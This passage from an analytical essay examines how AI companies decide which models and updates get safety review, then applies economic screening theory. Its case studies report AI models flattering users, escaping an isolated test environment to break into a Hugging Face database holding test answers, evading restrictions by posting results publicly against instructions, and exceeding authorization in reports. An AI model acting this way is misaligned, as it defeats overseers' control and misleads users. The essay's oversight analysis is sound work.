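The label had some basis in company policy. CyberScoop cites a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritise safety testing only for generative models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. GPT-4.1 did not meet that description, and OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, two days later. But GPT-4.1 was a large improvement on GPT-4o, which many developers would replace with it. It solved about 55 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, compared with 33 percent for GPT-4o. It could also take in about a million tokens at once, nearly eight times as many as GPT-4o.

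"Frontier" describes a model's rank among its rivals and is a poor guide to how much the model has changed since its predecessor was last tested. A company that already has a very strong model can release many large improvements that remain below that model's level.

Outside researchers soon found differences between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Owain Evans, who studies AI alignment, reported that after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o did. SplxAI, a security start-up, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found GPT-4.1 more likely than GPT-4o to stray off topic and to allow deliberate misuse. Neither result suggests a catastrophic risk, but customers would expect to find such results in a system card, and OpenAI had not published one for GPT-4.1.

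OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations, though substantial, differed from those for a frontier model. On the same day, OpenAI launched a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1, so it had done at least some testing. OpenAI did not publish a card for the model, but that does not establish whether the SAG reviewed it.

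Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, called it the company's most intelligent model, and within days offered it to all users of the free Gemini app. It had not published a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. She said Google had already done safety testing and red-teaming.

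Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model, and critics said the card lacked detail. Google later disclosed in a technical report that 2.5 Pro had passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks, which meant it needed close watching, but had not reached the critical capability level. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was honouring them.

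"Experimental" is a commercial term that companies use to warn customers that a product may change or fail. It doesn't limit what the model can do or who can use it, so a person planning a cyberattack could have used the experimental version as easily as the finished one. A trigger tied to public access would avoid this problem because it would apply whatever the launch team called the model.

### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

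OpenAI reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, before releasing it in February 2026. There was a dispute about whether the model's rating also required safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, the first the company had launched with that rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the preset marks on all three of OpenAI's cyberattack tests. In one, a set of simulated network attacks, it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model warranted a High rating, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. Its Safety Advisory Group then found that the safeguards against cyber misuse were good enough.

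Under the Preparedness Framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against harm from its own misalignment, such as deceiving staff or evading monitoring, before large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that they are required only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

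The phrase appears in a table that lists risks and safeguards in separate columns. In the risk column, OpenAI says that a model able to get around its sandboxes or monitoring could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, stop the company from tracking other dangers. In the safeguards column, it calls for protection against misalignment without attaching a condition. The watchdog applies the safeguards column as written. OpenAI reads the two columns together and concludes that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't pose the risk and doesn't need the protection.

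Another part of the framework supports the watchdog's case. OpenAI suggests that staff can cite a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously when they argue that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. Staff would then have to support that claim with evidence in the review of those safeguards, rather than use it as a reason to go without them. In OpenAI's defence, its spokesperson told Nolan that the SAG was among those who had judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

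The evidence for that judgement was mixed. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. Its definition is demanding, because a model must carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular, which supports OpenAI's judgement. Yet in the same system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model had become better at sabotage when told to attempt it, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

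OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It assumed that the model had the relevant cyberattack ability because it could not rule that out, but that the model lacked the relevant autonomy ability because tests had not demonstrated it. If it had applied the cautious standard to both, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards under either reading of the phrase.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as an evasion of the rules and part of a wider pattern in which companies put launches ahead of their commitments. The case alone doesn't prove this, because careless drafting or an honest disagreement would look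 the same from outside. Still, OpenAI wrote the sentence, left it unchanged for almost ten months, and then interpreted it while preparing a launch. OpenAI later introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models, so less depends on the phrase.

### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

OpenAI reviewed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and some testers noticed that something was wrong, so a better-worded trigger would not have helped.

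GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI regularly adjusted its personality. OpenAI put each update through automated tests, hands-on trials by expert testers and safety checks. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

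The automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a feeling the testers could not quite explain, and it chose to launch.

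OpenAI finished rolling out the new version of the model on Friday, April 25. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. In a May 2 account, the company said that launching the update had been the wrong decision.

None of the Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds would have helped. Sycophancy was not among its categories, and OpenAI had removed persuasion, the nearest one, ten days before the launch. The testers' warning reached the people in charge, so screening had not failed. But OpenAI had no rule for how much a tester's doubts should count against a good score, and it went with the score.

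OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B test results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had considered the April update fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, but afterwards it concluded that it should not regard any launch as small.

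The new rule can block harmless updates, because testers often feel uneasy about them. Suppose testers have doubts about 20 of the 60 updates in a year, and 2 of those 20 would do real harm. Blocking all 20 would stop 18 harmless updates along with the 2 harmful ones. OpenAI could instead make unease a trigger for escalation, giving each doubtful update two more days of testing while someone tries to work out what bothered the testers. That would add 40 days of testing a year and might still catch both harmful updates. In April 2025, two extra days of testing for flattery would quite possibly have been enough, since OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full launch.

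### A model withdrawn from internal use

OpenAI's existing tests also missed the behaviour of an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had become known in May 2026 for disproving a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) disclosed that the company had temporarily stopped its own staff from using the model.

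While staff were using the model in a limited, monitored deployment, it behaved in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models would have given up. In one case it posted a result on a public website after staff had told it to share the result only on Slack.

The company had designed many of its controls around single actions, which staff or software could allow or block. Over hours or days, each action could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Tests built for shorter tasks gave the model less opportunity to show this behavior. A rule requiring a passing score before internal use would therefore have allowed the company to use the model.

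An event-based trigger worked instead, as staff saw the incidents and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

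That replay is only modest evidence, because a model may not misbehave the same way twice, as OpenAI acknowledges, and because the company graded the severity itself. One case it graded as low severity involved a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and that failed only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards. It had made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and was still tuning it to interrupt staff less often.

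Transformer observed that no law required the pause. Withdrawing a popular research tool also slowed OpenAI's own work, so the company deserves credit for pausing. But it took at least ten weeks to disclose the public posting. During that time it publicised the model's mathematical result without mentioning the misbehaviour, so outsiders heard about the model's success about two months before they could assess its risks.

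### What monitoring covered before the Hugging Face incident

A day later, OpenAI disclosed the incident at Hugging Face. During a test of hacking ability, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails, had left their isolated environment and broken into a Hugging Face database that contained the test's answers.

OpenAI's monitoring rules at the time centred on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not fully cover evaluations like this test. An isolated environment probably looked safer, and it was safer as long as the isolation held. But the test could go ahead without anyone having to decide that it was safe.

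Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as believing, based on later testing, that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI already knew how to build the safeguards it needed but had not used them everywhere they were needed.

Testers learn little about how well a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try, so OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. This version is less restrained than the one customers get. Staff can't restore the refusals without spoiling the test, so monitoring and isolation matter more during an evaluation than after release.

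OpenAI responded by pausing all use of frontier models in research-cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of job before letting it resume. This broad rule must have stopped a lot of harmless work, and OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays. But the rule was simple enough for engineers to apply at once, without first estimating which jobs were dangerous.

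The legal triggers for reporting also appear to have had a gap. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, called this perhaps the most striking AI security incident to date and argued that it seemingly would not be reportable under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or a similar law in Illinois.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring in place. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models left their environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

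This was a favourable test, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the new system. Replaying one incident also can't show how often the system raises false alarms, or whether it would notice a different kind of misbehaviour. An incident in September is better evidence, because the alert came from a real run whose outcome nobody knew in advance. During training, a model reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. This is also a single case, though, and OpenAI chose to publish it.

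In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The count is hard to interpret without a definition of an incident, which could mean anything from a harmless alert to a break-in.

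OpenAI has since announced agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions, among other material. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Records of flagged behaviour are useful for judging how staff handle alerts, but they leave out whatever the monitoring did not flag. Transluce's work is closer to a search for missed cases, if its staff may look beyond the activities that OpenAI already tests.

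### A release that a review stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its tasks and its authorization, or for how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* adds that the model was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult.

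According to Jain, a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle gets more done but is also more likely to go beyond what the user authorized. A product team that measured only completed tasks might well have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-4o, but the result was the opposite. In both cases, a model did better on something users value but behaved worse. By 2026, OpenAI had tests for part of that behaviour and a stated policy that such behaviour could block a launch. Jain did not give reaching a capability threshold as a reason for the decision. OpenAI reviewed the model because it planned to release it, and the model failed a standard of conduct for which the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold.

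It is hard to know how much credit the rules deserve. OpenAI made the decision two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in the same month that Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down and Altman endorsed the idea. A launch that went wrong would have been unusually damaging then, and the same test results might have led to a different decision in a calmer year. Jain also did not give the scores or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly.

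### Causes of the failures, and the cases nobody sees

| Case | Cause | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features and the test in India | Launch or announcement without the required approval | Launch software that checks for a recorded approval |
| GPT-4.1 | Category label ("not frontier") | Comparison with the model it replaces |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Category label ("experimental") | A trigger tied to public access |
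| GPT-5.3-Codex | Ambiguous wording | A condition stated next to the safeguard it limits |
| GPT-4o update | Human concern with no set weight | Extra testing whenever testers have doubts |
| Long-running model | Activity outside the scope of the tests | Tests as long as the real tasks |
| Hugging Face incident | Activity outside the scope of monitoring | Monitoring of every job that uses tools |

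Fixed triggers would have helped most with the labels and the Hugging Face incident, because anyone can see whether the public has access to a model or whether a job uses tools. They would have done little about GPT-4o or the long-running model, because OpenAI had not yet learned to measure the relevant kind of behaviour in either case. People noticed it before any test detected it. In the GPT-4 cases, enforcement would have helped more than a better definition.

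The label cases also differ from the rest because what is known to have been missing for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a public document, and both companies had done at least some testing. These cases are good evidence of how a label can exempt a model from a rule, but weak evidence that a hazardous model escaped review.

These cases can't show how common each cause is, because only failures that became public can be studied, and some kinds are much easier to spot than others. Anyone can notice that a new model has no system card, but hardly anyone outside a company can notice that a product team gave an old model a new tool and wrongly decided that the increase in capability was not "substantial". The table contains no clear example of that misjudgement. It may still be the most common failure, since most of the companies' rules for updates rely on such judgements and a wrong one usually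 leaves no public trace unless harm follows.

Companies also differ in how many of their missed cases become public. OpenAI has been through a public trial, its former employees have spoken to reporters, and it tends to publish accounts of its own mistakes. If half of one company's missed cases became public and only a twentieth of another's, ten known cases at the first and one at the second would both imply a total of 20 missed cases. The fact that most cases in this section come from OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that it screens worse than its competitors.

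Successful reviews are even harder to count. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because a newspaper learned that OpenAI had shelved a flagship model. A company has little reason to announce that a reviewer sent back a fine-tuned version or had a team remove a risky tool before launch, so outsiders cannot weigh these successes against the failures.

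## The theory of where to set a filter

The known cases at AI companies can't show how much a company should send to review, but economists have studied similar choices in firms, banks and legal systems. Their models simplify a great deal, but they help explain why a screener may send too little or too much.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a company is about to launch a change. Let p be the chance that the change is hazardous, d the chance that a review would catch the hazard, L the loss that the company would avert by catching it, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. On average, a review averts a loss of p × d × L. The company should therefore refer the change when

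p × d × L > c

which is the same as p > c / (d × L).

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $50,000, catches 90 percent of hazards, and averts a loss of $10 million when it catches one. The company should then review any change with more than about a 0.56 percent chance of being hazardous (50,000 / 9,000,000). Reviewing a change with a 2 percent chance would avert an average loss of $180,000, well above the cost of the review.

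Awkwardly, the rule makes the cases that reviewers understand least seem least worth sending to them. If reviewers would catch only 10 percent of some new kind of hazard, the threshold rises from 0.56 to 5 percent. This is a better reason to improve the reviews than to stop referring such cases.

For catastrophic risks, the threshold is close to zero. If the loss were $500 billion, the company should refer any change with more than about a one in nine million chance of causing it. Nobody can estimate chances that small, and a company that tried to follow the rule would review nearly everything. In practice, the limit is the reviewers' time. If they can handle only 100 cases a year, reviewing one case means not reviewing another, and the best the company can do is rank its changes by p × d × L and review the top 100.

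Self-assessment changes the calculation. A product team bears the full delay, but if something goes wrong it bears only a share of the loss, s. It gains from a referral only when

p > c / (s × d × L)

If the team gets a tenth of the benefit of a review, its threshold is 5.6 percent instead of 0.56 percent. It no longer sends the change with a 2 percent chance of being hazardous to review, because the review is worth $18,000 to the team and costs it $50,000. Even if the team estimates the risk perfectly, it sends too few changes to review because most of the benefit goes to other people.

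This version somewhat overstates the team's threshold, because the team doesn't usually pay the reviewers' salaries. If it bore only half of the review's cost, its threshold would be 2.8 percent, still five times too high. Many engineers also care about harm to strangers, which raises s in practice. But the company as a whole also has an incentive to set the threshold too high, since the public would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe. Moving the screening from the product team to a central safety office corrects for the difference between the team's incentives and the company's, but not for the difference between the company's and the public's.

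### A strict screen and a loose one

The referral rule treats each change separately, but reviewers divide their time among all of them. In another invented example, a company makes 1,000 changes in a year, of which 10 are hazardous. It can use a strict screen, which flags 70 percent of the hazardous changes and 5 percent of the harmless ones, or a loose screen, which flags 95 percent of the hazardous changes and 30 percent of the harmless ones.

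| | Strict screen | Loose screen, careful reviews | Loose screen, overloaded reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous changes referred | 7 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless changes referred | 49.5 | 297 | 297 |
| Total referrals | About 57 | About 307 | About 307 |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Hazards stopped | 6.3 | 8.55 | 4.75 |

If the reviewers stay careful, the loose screen is better for the company. It adds 250 referrals, of which 2.5, or 1 percent, are hazardous. That is above the company's 0.56 percent threshold, so the extra reviews are worthwhile. A team with a 5.6 percent threshold would choose the strict screen.

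If the same reviewers must review five times as many cases, they may rush. If their detection rate falls from 90 to 50 percent, the loose screen stops 4.75 hazards, compared with 6.3 for the strict one. The extra referrals add 1.25 stopped hazards (2.5 × 0.5), but the rushed reviewers miss 2.8 hazards they would have caught among the original referrals (7 × 0.4). The two screens stop the same number of hazards when the detection rate under the loose screen is about 66 percent.

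The size of that fall is an assumption here, though hospitals have measured how staff respond to frequent alarms. A company can also reduce the fall by having the screener attach a rough estimate of the danger to each referral, so that reviewers can spend most of their time on the worst 57 cases and look at the other 250 briefly. Reviewers can't do this if the screener only marks each case yes or no.

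### Two screeners instead of one

A company can also add a second screener, and the result depends on what happens when the two disagree. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a "hierarchy", in which a project goes ahead only if both evaluators approve it, with a "polyarchy", in which either can approve it alone. The hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

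In safety screening, the hierarchy corresponds to a rule that both screeners must clear a change before it skips review, so that either can refer it. Suppose each screener catches 70 percent of hazards with 5 percent false alarms, as in the strict screen, and that they make their errors independently. Both miss a hazard 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so referral by either catches 91 percent. If a referral needs both, it catches only 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7). Applied to the same 1,000 changes, the possible arrangements look like this:

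| A change goes to review if flagged by | Hazards caught | False alarms | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener working alone | 70% | 5% | 57 |
| Either of two | 91% | 9.75% | 106 |
| Both of two | 49% | 0.25% | 7 |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 14.3% | 151 |
| At least two of three | 78.4% | 0.7% | 15 |

If a case is referred whenever either of two strict screeners flags it, the company catches nearly as many hazards as with the loose screen and sends reviewers about a third as many cases. A company worried about overloading its reviewers might therefore do better to hire a second strict screener than to loosen the first one's standard.

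Warnings often pass through a chain in which every person has to agree to forward them. If an engineer tells a manager, who tells a director, who tells the reviewers, and each passes on 70 percent of the real hazards they hear about or find, only 34 percent reach the reviewers (0.7³). Each person's judgement adds another point at which a real warning can be lost, even though that person may see it as a safeguard. Letting the engineer contact the reviewers directly avoids the losses at the manager and director.

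Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. If each of n members approves a given kind of project with probability p, the chance that at least k of them approve it is

h = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. They found that a majority is the best requirement when members are equally likely to make either kind of error and a project chosen at random would break even. If bad projects are more common or more costly, and members are likelier to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, the committee should require more approvals.

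The hypothetical screeners fit that description, since each misses 30 percent of hazards but flags only 5 percent of harmless changes. Referring a change when any one of the three flags it, instead of requiring two, adds about 136 reviews and catches 1.9 more hazards. Under the referral rule, this is worthwhile when d × L is more than about 72 times the cost of a review. In the earlier figures, d × L was 180 times that cost, so one flag should be enough if the reviewers can handle 151 cases.

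Extra screening also costs money. In a committee every member looks at every project, whereas in a hierarchy or polyarchy the second evaluator sees only what the first leaves undecided. If either of two screeners can refer a change, the second has to examine the about 943 changes that the first cleared, compared with only 57 if both must agree to refer it. Sah and Stiglitz note that if evaluation cost nothing, an organisation could eliminate errors in selecting projects by adding evaluators.

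That result depends on the model's weakest assumption, that the screeners' errors are independent. Two product managers who read the same launch document and want the same launch will tend to miss the same hazards. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means independent and 1 means identical), referring a launch when either manager flags it catches 80.5 percent of hazards instead of 91, with 7.4 percent false alarms. Requiring both to flag it catches 59.5 percent, with 2.6 percent false alarms. If their errors are identical, both arrangements catch 70 percent with 5 percent false alarms, the same as a single screener. A security specialist who knows different things from the product manager is therefore more useful than a second product manager, even if the specialist is no more accurate.

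Sah and Stiglitz also assume that everyone has the same goal and ability, and passes on only a yes or a no. Despite these simplifications, the model's basic predictions did well in its first large test. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions at 609 mutual funds. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to work out how many managers had to agree, and later returns to judge which purchases and omissions had been mistakes. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones.

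This supports the direction of the effects, but not figures as exact as 91 and 49 percent. Fund managers also find out fairly soon how a stock performed, whereas a safety screener may never learn that a change was hazardous.

The model can fail if people work less carefully once they have a colleague to rely on. In *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien had pairs of volunteers accept or reject images of a red circle. The circle's size and position determined whether accepting it won or lost a point. Participants put in less effort when they clearly understood how to exploit the arrangement, but not when the experimenters switched the roles at random.

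If two independent screeners each caught 50 percent of hazards instead of 70 because the other was there, referral by either would catch 75 percent, barely better than one careful person. Rotating who goes first is an easy precaution, though judging circles for points is very different from deciding whether to delay a colleague's launch. Christensen and colleagues also cite a field study in which middle managers passed on fewer ideas when the hierarchy around them was steeper. If managers treat warnings the same way, a long chain loses even more of them than the multiplication suggests.

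### How penalties can produce too many reports

The product team in the first example referred too few hazards because it bore only a small share of the loss. Punishing teams for hazards they fail to refer could correct this, but it can go too far. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how, using the reports that banks file on suspected money laundering.

In his model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and get an imperfect signal of whether the money is dirty. It then decides whether to file a report, also at a cost. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and chooses how hard to investigate. If investigators prove laundering that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

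A bank that has seen the signal reports when

chance of laundering × chance that investigators uncover it × fine > cost of reporting

This has the same form as the referral rule, with the bank's own fine in place of the harm to society. Suppose that 1 percent of transactions are laundering, the signal is right 90 percent of the time, a report costs $100, and investigators uncover a tenth of unreported laundering. The chance of laundering is then 8.3 percent after a suspicious signal and 0.11 percent after a reassuring one. A fine above $12,000 makes it worthwhile for the bank to report transactions with a suspicious signal, though in practice the fine has to be somewhat higher, since it must also persuade the bank to pay for monitoring. A fine above $892,000 makes it worthwhile to report transactions with a reassuring signal as well.

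At that point the bank reports every transaction, so a report no longer helps investigators find laundering. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering falls from 8.3 percent back to 1 percent, the same as for a transaction picked at random. In the model, the government then prosecutes no more laundering than it would if banks filed no reports, although everyone has paid for monitoring and paperwork. Takáts calls this pattern, in which prosecutions first rise with fines and then fall, an "information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates tax rates to tax revenue.

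He suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report to make banks consider how needless reports dilute useful ones. Fines should even fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, which already raises the bank's chance of a fine.

American data from the time fit the model. Fines by the US Treasury's financial crime unit for neglecting such reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed investigators' work in many ways during this period, so the decline in prosecutions may have had little to do with the quality of reports.

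Better-controlled evidence from Italy suggests otherwise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This doesn't rule out crying wolf under extreme penalties, because the study examined inspections, not very large fines. But it does suggest that banks under ordinary pressure can report more without making their reports useless.

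Crying wolf is probably not the main danger when AI product teams screen their own projects, because referring a change delays its launch, which already discourages needless referrals much as Takáts's fee would. The problem is more likely with automated monitoring. A false alarm has little effect on the engineers who set the alert level, while a missed break-in could get them fired. They have good reason to set the level low and leave the security team to handle the extra alerts.

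Takáts also assumes that a bank cannot convey everything it knows about a customer in a short report. Within a single company, however, a team can usually explain what worries it, say how confident it is and answer questions, so reviewers can distinguish a serious referral from a defensive one. A company loses this advantage if it reduces referrals to a checkbox.

### Passing hard cases upward

The screeners discussed so far have similar knowledge, but in most organisations a few experts know much more than everyone else, and the organisation must decide which cases deserve their time. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm in which workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. This makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve a given problem. It would be wasteful to train everyone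 to handle rare problems or to ask the specialists about everything.

Suppose a product group faces 100 safety questions a week and its own staff can settle 85. The other 15 go to an expert, who spends an hour on each. An expert with 30 hours a week can serve two groups. If the company trains the staff to settle 90 questions, only 10 go to the expert, who can then serve three groups. The company has to weigh the cost of training many people against the cost of expert time. In Garicano's model, easier communication leads workers to pass more problems upward, while easier learning lets them settle more themselves.

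Much of this applies well to safety review. A company with a handful of specialists in biological weapons should not have them read every change to a chatbot's tone. If the specialists repeatedly get the same question, they can write out the answer and let product staff apply it.

But the model depends on workers recognising when they can't solve a problem. A worker who fails to repair a machine can see that it still doesn't work, but a team that wrongly thinks a change is safe gets no such signal. Suppose that of the 10 hazardous changes in the earlier example, 6 strike the team as unusual and 4 look routine. If the team refers everything that seems hard to the experts, they will see at most 6 of the hazardous changes, however skilled they are. OpenAI's rule on ambiguous cases has the same limitation.

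Workers in Garicano's model also have no reason to hide a problem, because they all work towards the firm's output, but a product team with a launch date does have a reason to hide one.

The evidence for the model comes from other kinds of work. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a review of the field, reports that the still young empirical literature had confirmed many of the model's main implications. Garicano is reviewing support for his own model, and the research concerns matters such as wages, productivity and trade, where mistakes eventually show up in the results. It gives little reason to think that staff will recognise a hazard they have never seen. A company can compensate by teaching staff a few signs that a case is not routine, such as a new permission or an unexplained jump in a test score, and requiring them to refer any case that shows one,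 even if it seems easy.

### Rules, standards and the two kinds of trigger

Such a list of signs is a fixed trigger that someone has to write before the cases arrive. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, someone decides afterwards what it required. Rules take more effort to write because lawmakers have to think through the cases in advance, while standards take more effort to apply because people have to interpret the words each time.

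Rules are therefore the better choice for situations that come up often. Suppose safety staff need 400 hours to write a good fixed trigger, and teams then need half an hour per change to apply it. A discretionary trigger takes 40 hours to write and three and a half hours of discussion per change. The fixed trigger takes less total time once the company makes more than 120 changes (360 / 3). At 1,000 changes it takes 900 hours, compared with 3,540 for the discretionary one. For an event that happens twice a year, such as the launch of an entirely new kind of model, the 400 hours are mostly wasted, and having experts discuss each case takes less time.

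A rule can also cover too much or too little, as a trigger for every command-line tool would. Kaplow separates this question from the choice between rules and standards, because a rule can be as detailed as its author likes. A company that finds a single compute multiple too crude could write a longer rule, such as a list of thirty permissions and test results, instead of switching to a standard such as "substantial increase". The longer rule would take more work to write and maintain.

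The greater weakness of fixed triggers is that people can design around them. American banks have to report any cash transaction above $10,000, and as Takáts describes, money launderers respond by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. A product team could similarly avoid a trigger for tools that run commands by shipping one update that lets a model save files on a server and another that makes the server run those files. Neither update contains the listed tool. The team may not intend to evade review, since engineers naturally prefer the plan that launches sooner. Merger control offers data on how common such avoidance is.

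Because launderers split deposits to stay under the reporting threshold, American regulators added a discretionary trigger in 1996 that required banks to report "suspicious" activity. They deliberately left the word vague so that launderers could not learn exactly what to avoid and banks would have to keep up with new methods. A discretionary trigger can adapt to such changes without anyone rewriting it.

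Deliberate vagueness works there because the bank applies the trigger to somebody else. In self-assessment, the team that wants to avoid review also decides what the vague word means, so it can interpret the trigger in its own favor instead of designing around it. The team also knows best how much a delay would cost, whereas Kaplow's basic comparison treats the costs of compliance as common knowledge. If a team says that a review would ruin its launch, a screener has no easy way to check. A discretionary trigger is therefore much safer in the hands of someone outside the team, and safer still if that person must record the reason for each decision for an auditor to examine later.

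Kaplow's argument is theoretical, and the experience of bank regulators doesn't settle which kind of trigger catches more. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) recounts how both the United States and Europe have moved in recent years from rule-based reporting towards reporting based on the bank's own assessment of risk. They did so because of excessive and useless reporting, which shows that regulators found the volume of reports hard to manage, but not that relying on banks' judgement uncovers more laundering.

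A company can use both kinds of trigger and send a change to review if it meets either. Suppose a fixed trigger catches 60 percent of hazards with 4 percent false alarms, and a screener's judgement catches 50 percent with 3 percent. If their errors are independent, together they catch 80 percent of hazards with about 7 percent false alarms. Independence is more plausible here than with two similar people, because a compute rule and a specialist fail for different reasons. But the screener has to examine changes that met no fixed trigger as carefully as any others, because her judgement adds almost nothing if she assumes the rule has already dealt with them.

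## Hospital trials and merger data on how thresholds perform

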